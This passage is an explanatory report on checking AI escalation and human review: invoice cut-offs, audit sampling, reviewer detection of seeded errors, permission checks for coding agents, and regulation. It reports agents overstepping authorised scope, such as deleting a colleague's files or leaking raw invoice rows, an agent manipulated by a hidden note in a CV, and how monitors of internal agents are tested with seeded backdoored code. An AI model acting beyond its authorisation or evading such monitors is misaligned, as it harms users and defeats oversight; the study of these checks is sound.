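The failure rate is the least certain number here. After a year of tests without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as three failures a year, by the same reasoning as the rule of 3. A company with little experience of its system should probably plan for at least one a year.

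### Tests after a change

The formula assumes that failures arrive at a steady rate, which is roughly true of equipment that fails at random before it starts to wear out. Fixed logic in software rarely fails at random. The comparison with 80 will usually keep working until somebody changes the program, a setting or something connected to it, so a test is most useful straight after a change.

Financial auditors rely on the same idea. *AS 2201*, a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, lets an auditor skip the yearly test of a fully automated control after verifying that it hasn't changed since the last test. The company must also have effective controls over who can change and run its programs. The auditor still has to retest the control eventually.

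An unchanged program can still stop working properly. The PCAOB's examples are interest calculations that depend on a table of rates, and a control that assumes every amount is positive and fails when credits appear. An invoice company that starts receiving credit notes could have the second problem. The exemption suits the comparison with the cut-off much better than it suits the AI's readings, which can get worse when suppliers change their layouts, even if the software doesn't change.

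For the invoice company, the tests after each kind of change might look like this:

| Change | Rerun the test suite? | Grade a new sample of outputs? |
|---|---|---|
| New model, or a new version of it | Yes | Yes, because both the readings and the scores can change |
| New prompt | Yes | Yes, for the same reason |
| New cut-off or rule | Yes, with the expected routes taken from the new policy | Yes, from the invoices that the new rule releases |
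| New layout from a large supplier | No | Yes, for that layout |
| New payment program | Yes, including a correction by the clerk | No |
| New settings or permissions in the live system | Yes, partly by live injection | No |

According to HKMA, banks reviewed their monitoring systems every 12 to 24 months, and some also did so after events such as a surge in alerts, a new product or a new method of laundering money. A company that tests after changes still needs scheduled tests, because a vendor may update a model without announcing it and an administrator may forget to mention a changed setting. But it can run the scheduled tests less often. If tests after changes found four out of five failures at once, scheduled tests would have to find only one failure every five years. The cheapest interval in the example would then rise from 4.4 days to about 10 days.

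### Why the released error rate needs a random sample

Injected inputs can't measure the released error rate, however many the company uses, because the tester decides how common each kind of case is. Of the 25 damaged invoices that went out without review in the earlier example, 12% were wrong. Suppose real auto-applied invoices that are easier to read have an error rate of 0.1%. The released error rate then depends on how many real auto-applied invoices are as hard to read as the damaged ones, which the test can't show. If 1 in 100 are, the rate is about 0.2%, but if 10 in 100 are, it is about 1.3%.

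A random audit sample includes hard and easy invoices in about their actual proportions. To rule out a released error rate of 1%, the company must audit 299 invoices and find no errors. At $4 each, the audits cost about $1,200. Spread over a month, that is 10 invoices a day out of 970. The number hardly depends on how many invoices the company processes, so a company ten times as large also needs 299.

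Outputs with low confidence scores contain more errors, but auditing mainly those outputs under-represents errors among confident ones, as Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*. They instead divide outputs into bands by score, draw a random sample from each band, and weight each band's result by the band's size. The scores don't have to be well calibrated, because the method uses them only to form groups.

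Weighting the bands by size can change the estimated error rate substantially. Suppose 900 of the day's 970 auto-applied invoices score 95 or more, and 70 score between 80 and 95. Over several weeks with the same mix, a clerk audits 150 from each band and finds 1 error in the upper band (0.7%) and 9 in the lower (6%). Pooling all 300 gives an error rate of 3.3%. Weighting the bands by size gives 1.05%, which is the better estimate for all auto-applied invoices.

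Choi and colleagues simulated audits that divide answers into bands by confidence and grade a sample from each band. They used GPT-5.5's answers to a large set of multiple-choice questions, 80.5% of which it got right. A plain random sample of 200 answers would estimate that accuracy with a typical error of about 2.8 percentage points, by the standard formula. Sampling 200 answers in proportion to the size of each band reduced the error slightly, to 2.46 points. Sampling equally from every band raised it to 4.56 points, because many of the grades went to bands that held few answers.

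Choi and colleagues tested whether a second AI could do the auditing, using 56 pairs of models in which one judged the other's answers. They still needed human grades to measure how often each judge was wrong. Only 6 pairs needed fewer human grades than auditing the answers directly, and none did on a second set of questions, which included images. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers, it was right 84% of the time, but the approach needed about four times as many human grades as direct auditing. A judge can be accurate mainly because most answers are correct. For example, if 98% of invoices are right, a judge that approves them all is 98% accurate but finds no errors.

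*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) presents a method in which people grade a random share of outputs and AI judges' opinions are used only to make the estimate more precise. Even when the judges were biased or tended to make the same mistakes, the method's statistical guarantee held and it needed fewer human grades than the alternatives tested. Auditors can also look at the results after every grade and stop when they have enough evidence, whereas the zero-failure formula requires them to fix the sample size in advance.

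An overall rate can still hide poor results in some categories. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) examined a language-model system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. An auditing program used each result to choose which cases to check next, and it soon concentrated on the weak categories. This is a good way to find problems, but the raw share of errors in such a sample overstates the overall error rate, as in the example with 300 invoices.

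### Sampling next to the cut-off

Banks use a more targeted kind of audit, called below-the-line testing, to detect money laundering. Their software scores accounts or transactions for risk and raises an alert when a score is above a set line. Investigators then sample cases from just below the line, which they wouldn't normally review, and check how many they should have reported. If they find many, the line is too high. With a confidence cut-off, the sample would come from just above the line, because nobody reviews the invoices there.

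U.S. Bank ran tests like this from 2007 until April 2012. According to the *Complaint* (2018) of the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, between 30% and 80% of the transactions sampled over one year led to a report of suspicious activity. The *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, gives an average of 50%. The bank had limited alerts to the number its investigators, about 30 people, could handle. For one monitoring tool, it cut the limit from 1,500 alerts a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009.

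Some employees wanted to investigate more cases, but the bank stopped the tests. When it later reviewed parts of the period, it filed 2,121 late reports on transactions worth about $719 million. Its parent company agreed to pay $528 million and accept responsibility, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*.

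One of the samples shows how few cases such a test can need. In 2014 a consultant hired by the bank checked 68 accounts that the software had flagged in 2013 but that fell below the alert limits. For 26 of them (38%), the consultant could find no reasonable explanation for the unusual activity. With a sample of 68, the true share could be anywhere from about a quarter to a half of such accounts. Even a quarter is far too many to ignore, although unexplained activity isn't proof of crime. A small sample was enough to reveal a problem this large, but it takes a much larger one to show that a limit is set correctly.

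Below-the-line tests don't cover cases far from the line. If the invoice company checks only invoices that score between 80 and 85, it won't find a misread total that scored 97. It needs the random audit sample to catch errors like that.

### Elusion tests in legal document review

In a US lawsuit, each side may have to hand over relevant emails, which it often finds with search terms. To check what was left out, lawyers can run an elusion test, in which they take a random sample of the documents that the search missed or reviewers rejected and count how many are relevant. The relevant share of the sample is the elusion rate. It corresponds to the released error rate, since both measure errors among cases that nobody was going to look at again.

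*Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*, a 2023 ruling in a patent case, gives an example. Its author, Favro, was the special master the court had appointed to settle disputes over documents. Deal Genius, one of the parties, sampled 2,397 of the documents it had left out and found 2 relevant ones, a rate of 0.08%. Scaling the sample up to all 662,502 left-out documents gives about 550 relevant ones (Favro, using the rounded rate, puts it at 530). Because the sample contained only two relevant documents, the true number could be anywhere from about 70 to 2,000.

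The other side then proposed one more search term. It found 28 documents, all relevant and none in the sample. Favro took this as a reason to doubt the test and ordered a further search. The order seems sensible, but the sample was not necessarily faulty. It covered about 0.4% of the documents, so it had roughly a 90% chance of missing all 28. A random sample is good for estimating how many errors remain, but a targeted search is much better at finding a small group of them once somebody suspects where they are.

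Favro also warns that a low elusion rate can mislead when the pile is full of irrelevant material, and Deal Genius had included years of unrelated emails. The invoice company has a similar problem, because most invoices are easy. Suppose 0.5% of its 970 auto-applied invoices are wrong, or about 5 a day, and the clerk's 30 include another 10 errors. The released error rate is only 0.5%, but a third of all the errors never reach the clerk. The company should report both figures.

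### Warning signs between tests

The workflow's own records can reveal a complete failure sooner than a weekly test. About 3% of the company's invoices normally go to the clerk, so the chance that none are escalated is about 5% for 100 invoices in a row and about 1 in 9,000 for 300. If the company raises an alarm after 300 invoices without an escalation, it will notice a complete failure in about a third of a day, after roughly 9 doubtful invoices have gone out, compared with 105 for weekly tests. It should expect about one false alarm a year, or more if doubtful invoices arrive in batches, for example because one supplier sends all its bad scans on Fridays.

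Partial failures take longer to detect. If escalations average 30 a day, chance alone will move the daily count between about 20 and 40. A fault that lets a fifth of the doubtful invoices through lowers the average to about 24, which is still within that range. Over a week, the total falls from 210 to 168, a drop that chance would rarely produce. Separate counts for each supplier, input channel and rule can reveal a fault that doesn't show in the total, such as a website upload that has sent nothing to the clerk for a week.

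Escalations can also fall for a good reason, such as a new scanner that produces clearer images. To find out, the company can immediately send a doubtful test invoice through and audit a few dozen of the invoices that went out since the fall began. A rise also deserves attention, because the AI may be having trouble with a new layout, and a longer queue leaves the clerk less time for each invoice.

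HKMA reports that banks gave their oversight committees figures on alerts every quarter. That is often enough to decide whether to adjust a threshold, but a broken invoice workflow could release more than a thousand doubtful invoices between reports. One bank in the review used a machine-learning model to dismiss low-risk alerts, had staff check a sample of them, and tracked the share the model had dismissed wrongly. That share is more informative than the number of alerts because it measures errors directly.

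A count fixed in advance is useless as a warning. For years, one of U.S. Bank's monitoring tools produced a set number of alerts each month, whatever customers were doing. A chart of those alerts would have stayed flat while the bank grew and suspicious transactions below the limit accumulated. The invoice company would have the same problem if it always sent the clerk the 60 lowest-scoring invoices. It would have to track the score of the sixtieth invoice instead.

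## Do reviewers catch the errors sent to them?

Reviewers miss many of the errors that reach them, and in some tests they miss most of them. Much of the evidence comes from seeded errors, which are outputs known to be wrong that are given to reviewers as a test.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic published a large test of this kind in August 2026, when it made automatic checking the default in Claude Code. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in which the agent asked permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Approving the command did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

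The testers refused the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, a language model that judges each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's figures also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Of the 116 commands that the check allowed, testers refused only 6 (5%). Adding human review to the check would therefore have increased the number of commands stopped only from 937 to 943.

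Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated check did equally well throughout. Fatigue or habit could explain the fall, but the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

In ordinary use, Claude Code's users reject 3% of single requests but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. The difference suggests that people think harder about a few large decisions than about many small ones. It doesn't prove that they are careless with single requests, because most commands are harmless and a plan gives people more to disagree with.

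Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have taken less care than usual. Even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands when protecting their own code, they would still miss about six in ten. More seriously, the comparison covers only dangerous commands. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so a buyer also needs to know how many harmless commands a check stops.

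Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker because a model graded the harm and users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes.

### What the automated check misses

The 89% applies to commands that are clearly dangerous. An automated check does much worse when the danger depends on what the user meant.

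Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested an earlier version of Anthropic's check in April. They built AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for routine software maintenance that make the user's aim clear but leave something open, such as how much the agent may delete. The system let through 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped. More than a third of all actions that changed something were edits to project files, which the check never examined. Among the actions it did examine, it missed 70.3% of the bad ones and blocked 31.9% of the good ones. Anthropic had reported a miss rate of 17% in real use. Both figures can be right, because the requests in AmPermBench are deliberately ambiguous.

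Newer versions still have the problem. In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same requests on three products (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). Claude Code's check approved 13 of 24 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised (54%), Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35 (80%), and OpenAI Codex's approved 78 of 84 (93%). With only 24 actions, Claude Code's true rate could be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters, and in two repeat runs its check approved 10 and 16 of the same actions.

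In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old files connected with a range of support tickets. The agent also deletes a colleague's files, and the check approves the deletion. The benchmark's rules allow the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't include this limit. Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke a rule that was in neither the request nor anything the agent had read.

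When the researchers added a sentence stating the limits, the checks missed 8% to 26% of those actions and blocked fewer permitted ones. Using a stronger model instead did not help the Codex check, which missed 82 of the 84 actions, compared with 77 in a repeat run with its usual model.

Users know whose files they want to delete, so they have information that the check lacks. Yang and colleagues didn't measure whether people would use that information, and the 13.6% is a reason to doubt that they would. Writing the limit down is a more dependable remedy. For example, an invoice company's software can enforce "no payments to a supplier whose contract has ended" only if it has that rule and a list of contracts.

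### Why people miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to overlook problems that an automated aid doesn't flag, and to follow its advice when the advice is wrong. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reviews research that found this bias in experts too, and found that training and instructions didn't prevent it. A clerk who sees $7,840 already filled in for the plumber's invoice may check only whether the creased scan could be read that way, and it could. If the clerk had to type the amount before seeing the machine's reading, the two numbers would differ. Typing the amount first takes longer, so the company might require this step only for the total and the bank account.

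People also miss rare things more often than common ones. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which people search images for a target, such as a weapon in a bag. Making the target rarer, with no other change, raised the miss rate from 10% to 30–40% or more. Radiologists and airport screeners show the same pattern. The miss rate rises mainly because people demand more evidence before they report a target, and they may also stop searching sooner. Their ability to tell a target from everything else stays about the same.

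A confidence cut-off reduces this problem because it fills the queue with likely errors. Of the 30 doubtful invoices the clerk reviews each day, 10 are wrong. A value trigger doesn't do this. In the earlier grid example, 20 invoices a day exceeded $10,000, and judging by their scores, only about one in 116 was wrong. A clerk reviewing them would see an error about every six days, so the clerk is most likely to miss the most expensive errors.

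Spending less time on each case when errors are rare can be sensible, if the reviewer's belief about the error rate is right. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search. If an output contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. The checking time that minimises total cost is then

V = κ ln(q / q\*), with q\* = κ / (c − R)

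Here q is the chance that the output is wrong, c is the minutes of work lost to a missed error, and R is the minutes of work needed to repair an error. If q is below q\*, checking isn't worthwhile. If q is above it, a reviewer who checks for the best length of time leaves a share q\* of the outputs wrong, however many were wrong at the start.

The clerk's $4 review takes about eight minutes, so a $200 error costs as much as 400 minutes of work. Suppose the clerk needs two minutes on average to find an error and almost no time to correct it. Then q\* is 2/400, or 0.5%. If a third of the invoices are wrong, the best checking time is 2 × ln(0.333/0.005), or 8.4 minutes.

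If the clerk believes that errors are ten times rarer than they are, the checking time falls to 3.8 minutes, and 5% of the invoices are still wrong afterwards. Per invoice, the company saves $2.30 of the clerk's time but loses an extra $9 in errors. The clerk would appear to have improved on a report that counts only invoices per hour.

Lijo tested this prediction on an AI reviewer that compared draft briefs with company filings. When the instructions gave an error rate ten times too low, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when the instructions gave the true rate. The experiment used one model and provides no direct evidence about people, but it shows that replacing a person with software doesn't remove the danger of trusting the first system too much.

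Fatigue and time pressure add to these problems. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that tools shouldn't treat repeated approval as a preference, because it may only mean that the user is tired. Reviewers who are careful in one task also aren't always careful in another. In a survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most of the code an agent wrote also said that they often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look. The 65 developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving actions this way more often than the other developers did for six of seven types of action. These figures are self-reported, so they are more likely to understate the problem than to exaggerate it.

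### Checking work that looks finished

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a bug that the supplied tests didn't detect. The instructions warned that those tests covered only basic functions. In the first round, people fixed 10 of 36 hidden bugs (28%). They then saw how their solutions had actually performed, and in the second round they fixed 18 of 35 (51%).

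People's confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had found the bug. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator. People averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the bug and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. A company can therefore learn more by timing its clerk's review of each invoice than by asking how sure the clerk is.

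In other tasks the agent's code visibly failed the tests. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden bugs that came in the task right after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group and some bugs were much harder than others, so the true difference could be much smaller. If the difference is real, the alertness that follows a failure wears off very quickly.

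Whether reviewers catch errors also depends on what they see. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to each approve or deny 12 requests from an AI agent. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions, often in a way that only earlier steps revealed. For example, a user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor report.csv. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, but the agent had copied raw invoice rows into the file several steps earlier.

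| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a sentence on the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

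Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, which also more than doubled the time they took. The sentence about the combined effect added 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this gain could be due to chance, because the plausible range runs from 3.8 points worse to 19.7 points better. Real reviewers would probably miss more than these volunteers did, because far fewer than half of real requests are unsafe.

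A full log can also mislead reviewers. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, using an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to compare the price of annual aquarium passes with that of daily tickets. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

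In a later study, people often accepted a wrong answer because the steps leading to it seemed reasonable. They recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions, though the tasks differed. The researchers then built a new display around that list. People found errors faster with it, but they weren't meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they were wrong. For the plumber's invoice, this suggests the clerk needs to see the scan beside the amount rather than an account of how the software arrived at it.

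*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that people who supervised an agent on websites with manipulative designs avoided more of the traps. But they concentrated on the agent's path and noticed less of what was around it.

Reviewers are least likely to notice a problem when the agent itself is working against them. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, had 303 people do realistic office tasks with an agent that an attacker had secretly manipulated, for instance through a hidden note in a job applicant's CV. Only 8.6% noticed anything wrong, although 75.3% had been confident they could recognise risks from AI. Warnings worked best when they interrupted the task and were easy to verify.

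### When reviewers lose practice

A reviewer who relies on an automated check for years may become worse at working without it. The closest evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Gan and Gan cite a study of several medical centres that had introduced AI to help find them. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those done without it afterwards.

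The study was observational, so the fall may not reflect a loss of skill. Doctors may have made less effort when the AI was off, or the patients may have been different. An invoice company could get clearer evidence by giving its clerk the same kind of seeded errors every few months, with the machine's reading hidden.

Li Gan, an economist, and Eric Gan, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argue that a better automated check can leave an organisation less able to catch errors when the check fails. While the check works, extra human skill prevents few errors, so the organisation has little reason to pay for staff to practise. In their numerical example, a better check raises detection from 86.8% to 99.3%, and the organisation stops routine practice. When the check first fails, staff detect 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% in an organisation that had kept the weaker check.

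These percentages come from a model, not from observation. The organisation in it gives up practice because the better check lowers its expected costs, even after allowing for failures. It starts retraining as soon as the check fails, and within ten periods the gap between the two organisations shrinks to six percentage points. The argument therefore matters most where even a few days of poor detection would be intolerable. In the example, keeping enough skill to detect at least half of all errors during any failure adds about 15% to the organisation's costs. A cheaper emergency measure is to have staff query more cases. If they tolerate false alarms on 20% of correct cases instead of 5%, detection at the start of the failure rises from 21.5% to 50.6%.

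Some regulators require practice for this reason. To keep an active licence, an American reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days. The invoice company could have its clerk read five invoices a day without seeing the machine's result. This would cost about $20 a day, and the company would also learn how well the clerk does without help.

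### Fake weapons and samples with hidden answers

The airport test with stored images of weapons is called threat image projection. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) explains that a screener who reports one of these images learns at once that it was a test. Supervisors track each screener's results, and anyone who falls below a monthly standard has to take more training.

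Many countries require threat image projection because screeners see real weapons too rarely for anyone to tell who is good at finding them. But Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, note that some projected images look unrealistic, which could make the system less effective. A screener might learn to recognise the projection instead of the weapon.

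The proficiency tests that laboratories mix into their routine work also have hidden answers. American laboratories face sanctions if they don't take part. These tests cover the whole laboratory, so a wrong answer could come from the analyser, a mix-up of tubes or the person who approved the result. To test only the reviewer, the laboratory would have to insert a wrong result after the measurement.

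### Do seeded errors improve detection or only measure it?

In laboratory experiments, people get better at finding rare targets when researchers seed extra ones. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a T among similar shapes. Only 10% of the ordinary images contained a T. When the researchers added 50 images and told the students after each one whether it had contained a T, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary images, with hardly any false alarms.

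In a second experiment, students looked for both T and O, and the added images mainly improved detection of whichever letter appeared in them more often. Later experiments suggested that the added images worked by making the target seem more common, not through the feedback alone. An invoice company that adds only misread totals as test errors should therefore expect little improvement in how often its clerk notices a changed bank account.

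Evidence from work closer to real screening is less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. Inserted cases may still help a single reviewer, but a second reviewer is a serious alternative where the stakes justify the cost. None of these experiments measured whether projected images help airport screeners find real weapons. The case for using seeded errors to measure detection is therefore stronger than the case for using them to improve it.

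Feedback can also backfire. Caruso and colleagues describe studies in which telling people after every case whether they were right made them miss rare targets more often, because they came to expect nothing after a long run of correct "nothing there" answers. The clerk should be told about each seeded error, but not about every correct approval.

Suppose the company adds one invoice with a seeded error each day to the 20 invoices above $10,000. This raises the share of those invoices with an error from 0.9% to 5.6% and costs one extra $4 review a day. If the clerk catches 32 of the first 40 seeded errors, the estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% range from 64% to 91%. A sample of 40 is enough to tell a good reviewer from one who approves everything, but too small to detect a fall from 80% to 75%.

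### Seeded flaws at AI companies

AI companies use software to monitor the AI agents they run internally, and people review a small part of what the software flags. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week. Other software filters and summarises these flags, and people then review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000.

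Pistillo and colleagues work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety. Apollo has placed failures in real records of agents' work to see whether the automated checks in Claude Code and Codex would find them. According to the report, no company has published a comparable test of the people who review what its internal monitors flag. (Anthropic's 1,053 testers stood in for users approving commands, which is a different job.)

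The proposal is to place known flaws, such as a code change with a hidden way in for attackers, throughout the agents' activity. The company would report what share got past both the software and the people. Placing the flaws before the monitoring stage matters because so few flags reach a person. Suppose the monitors flag 90% of the flaws, the filter passes half of those to a reviewer, and the reviewer recognises 80% of what arrives. The company catches 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 36%, of the flaws. A test that sent the flaws straight to the reviewer would have given a catch rate of 80%.

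The same method could test larger decisions. A company would have its AI agents submit flawed proposals, such as one to deploy a model, and count how many the responsible staff overrule. Each test takes up senior people's time, so the company would run few of them and the results would be imprecise.

Apollo also wants companies to report how long people take to act. In one incident at OpenAI, the monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began a review three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A sudden rise in flags could make delays much longer. At 50 reviews a week, working through 5,000 flags would take nearly two years, although a company would presumably find more reviewers in an emergency.

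Apollo already runs tests like these on automated checks, so it has an interest in seeing them spread. Still, a review rate of 50 in 100,000 flags is a good reason to want the measurement. That rate alone doesn't show that the reviews are failing, because the filter may be choosing the right 50 flags.

### Objections to seeded errors

People may behave differently when they suspect a test. Pistillo and colleagues accept that this probably makes detection look better than it is. The measured detection rate is then a best case, so a low rate is still useful to know. Anthropic's testers knew they were in a study and still missed 86% of the dangerous commands. A high rate is harder to interpret. The company can disguise seeded invoices as carefully as its other test invoices, and check whether the clerk spends longer on them than on real ones.

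Seeded errors, like a test suite built from past failures, also do little to show whether reviewers would catch unknown kinds of error. If every seeded error is a misread total, a clerk could catch them all without ever checking the currency.

Having two people review the same cases separately can help estimate how many errors there are, including ones nobody planted. If each finds 20 errors and 16 are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 20 / 16, or 25. They found 24 between them, so both probably missed one. The estimate assumes that the two miss errors independently. With Anthropic's figures for the testers and the automated check, the formula gives 143 × 937 / 137, or 978 dangerous commands, but there were 1,053. The estimate is too low because some commands were hard for both to recognise.

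Seeded errors take little time at the invoice company, adding one review a day. Their effect on trust depends more on how managers use the results. If clerks lose pay for missing a seeded error, it makes sense for them to query everything, which fills the queue with correct invoices. When several people miss the same error, it is better to look first at the screen and the workload.

Deceiving reviewers can raise detection further, but the gain isn't worth the risk. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which people found more targets after researchers told them that some of their correct answers had been misses. Staff who discovered that their employer did this would have no reason to believe its feedback again.

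### When to replace the reviewer with software

Review can save money even when reviewers catch few of the errors. The clerk's 30 doubtful invoices include 10 errors worth $2,000 in all, and reviewing them costs $120, so the review pays for itself if the clerk catches more than 6% of the errors. Even a clerk no better than Anthropic's testers would save $272 a day. Errors in the 20 large invoices cost about $516 a day on average and the reviews cost $80, so the clerk has to catch more than 15% of those errors.

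An automated check is the better choice when cases are frequent, errors are rare, and the software has the information needed to spot them. Examples include duplicate invoices, totals that don't match the purchase order, and permission requests from a coding agent when the danger is obvious from the command. Before switching, the company should test the check and the clerk on the same seeded errors, along with a few hundred correct invoices to see how many the check would stop.

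Software is a poor replacement for a human reviewer when the right answer depends on something nobody has written down, as in AmPermBench. It also can't assess information it doesn't have. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, gives the example of instructions that tell an agent to download a helper program before running tests. The command looks routine, but the program could steal the user's data. A person reviewing the command would probably miss that too, so Willison prefers to run agents without access to anything that could do serious harm.

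A second model may also repeat the first one's misreading. When an invoice is blocked, somebody still has to find the right amount, whereas a blocked coding agent can often try a safer command.

Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. Its own experiment shows why this works only if users have few actions to review. A developer who has just approved 50 routine commands is likely to approve the next one too, even if it deletes a customer database. If software handles the routine commands, the developer only has to read the important ones.

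## What do laws and regulators require?

Most rules on automated decisions are meant to ensure that a person can step in. Few require anyone to test whether escalation works, and hardly any call for evidence that reviewers catch errors. The table covers the EU's AI Act and General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the UK's version of the GDPR, New York's Part 504 regulation on money laundering, US guidance on the models banks use, and Singapore's framework for AI agents.

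| Rules | A person in the decision? | A documented threshold? | A test of the threshold? | Evidence that reviewers are effective? | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Able to intervene, but not in every case | Not for escalation | Not for escalation | No, only competence and training | High-risk duties start in December 2027 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, with exceptions | No | No | No | In force |
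| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Usually on request | No | No | No | In force since February 2026 |
| New York Part 504 | Yes, to investigate alerts | Yes | Yes | No | In force since 2017 |
| US bank guidance | No | The bank's own | Recommended | No | Not binding |
| Singapore's framework | Yes, at chosen checkpoints | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Voluntary |

The invoice company can probably set its cut-off wherever it likes, because reading invoices isn't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses and a decision to pay a supplier rarely has a serious effect on an individual. A lender using similar software to decide on personal loans would have much less freedom, because assessing people's creditworthiness is on the list and being refused a loan can seriously affect someone.

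### The EU AI Act

Article 14 requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must let these people understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, and override an output or stop the system, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

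Neither article requires a person to look at each decision. A lender could apply most of its loan decisions automatically and still comply with both. The exception is software that identifies people from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although some uses in policing and border control are exempt.

Article 9 requires the builder to test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the builder chooses in advance. These thresholds describe how well the system must perform and are separate from the confidence cut-off that a lender later sets in its own workflow. But if the builder's instructions specify a cut-off, Article 26 requires the lender to follow it.

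Gan and Gan point out that the Act doesn't specify how an organisation keeps its reviewers competent once AI does the routine work, or how anyone checks this. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) adds that a duty to make people aware of automation bias is hard to enforce. It also argues that the Act concentrates on the builder and gives too little weight to design and working conditions as causes of the bias. For example, a builder could put a warning in the manual, and the lender could still give each reviewer 400 cases a day. Since training and instructions haven't prevented automation bias in experiments, the warning alone would probably achieve little.

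These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them from their original start date of 2 August 2026. It took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA.

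### When a person's involvement counts

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

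Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee click "approve". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and the review can't be a token gesture.

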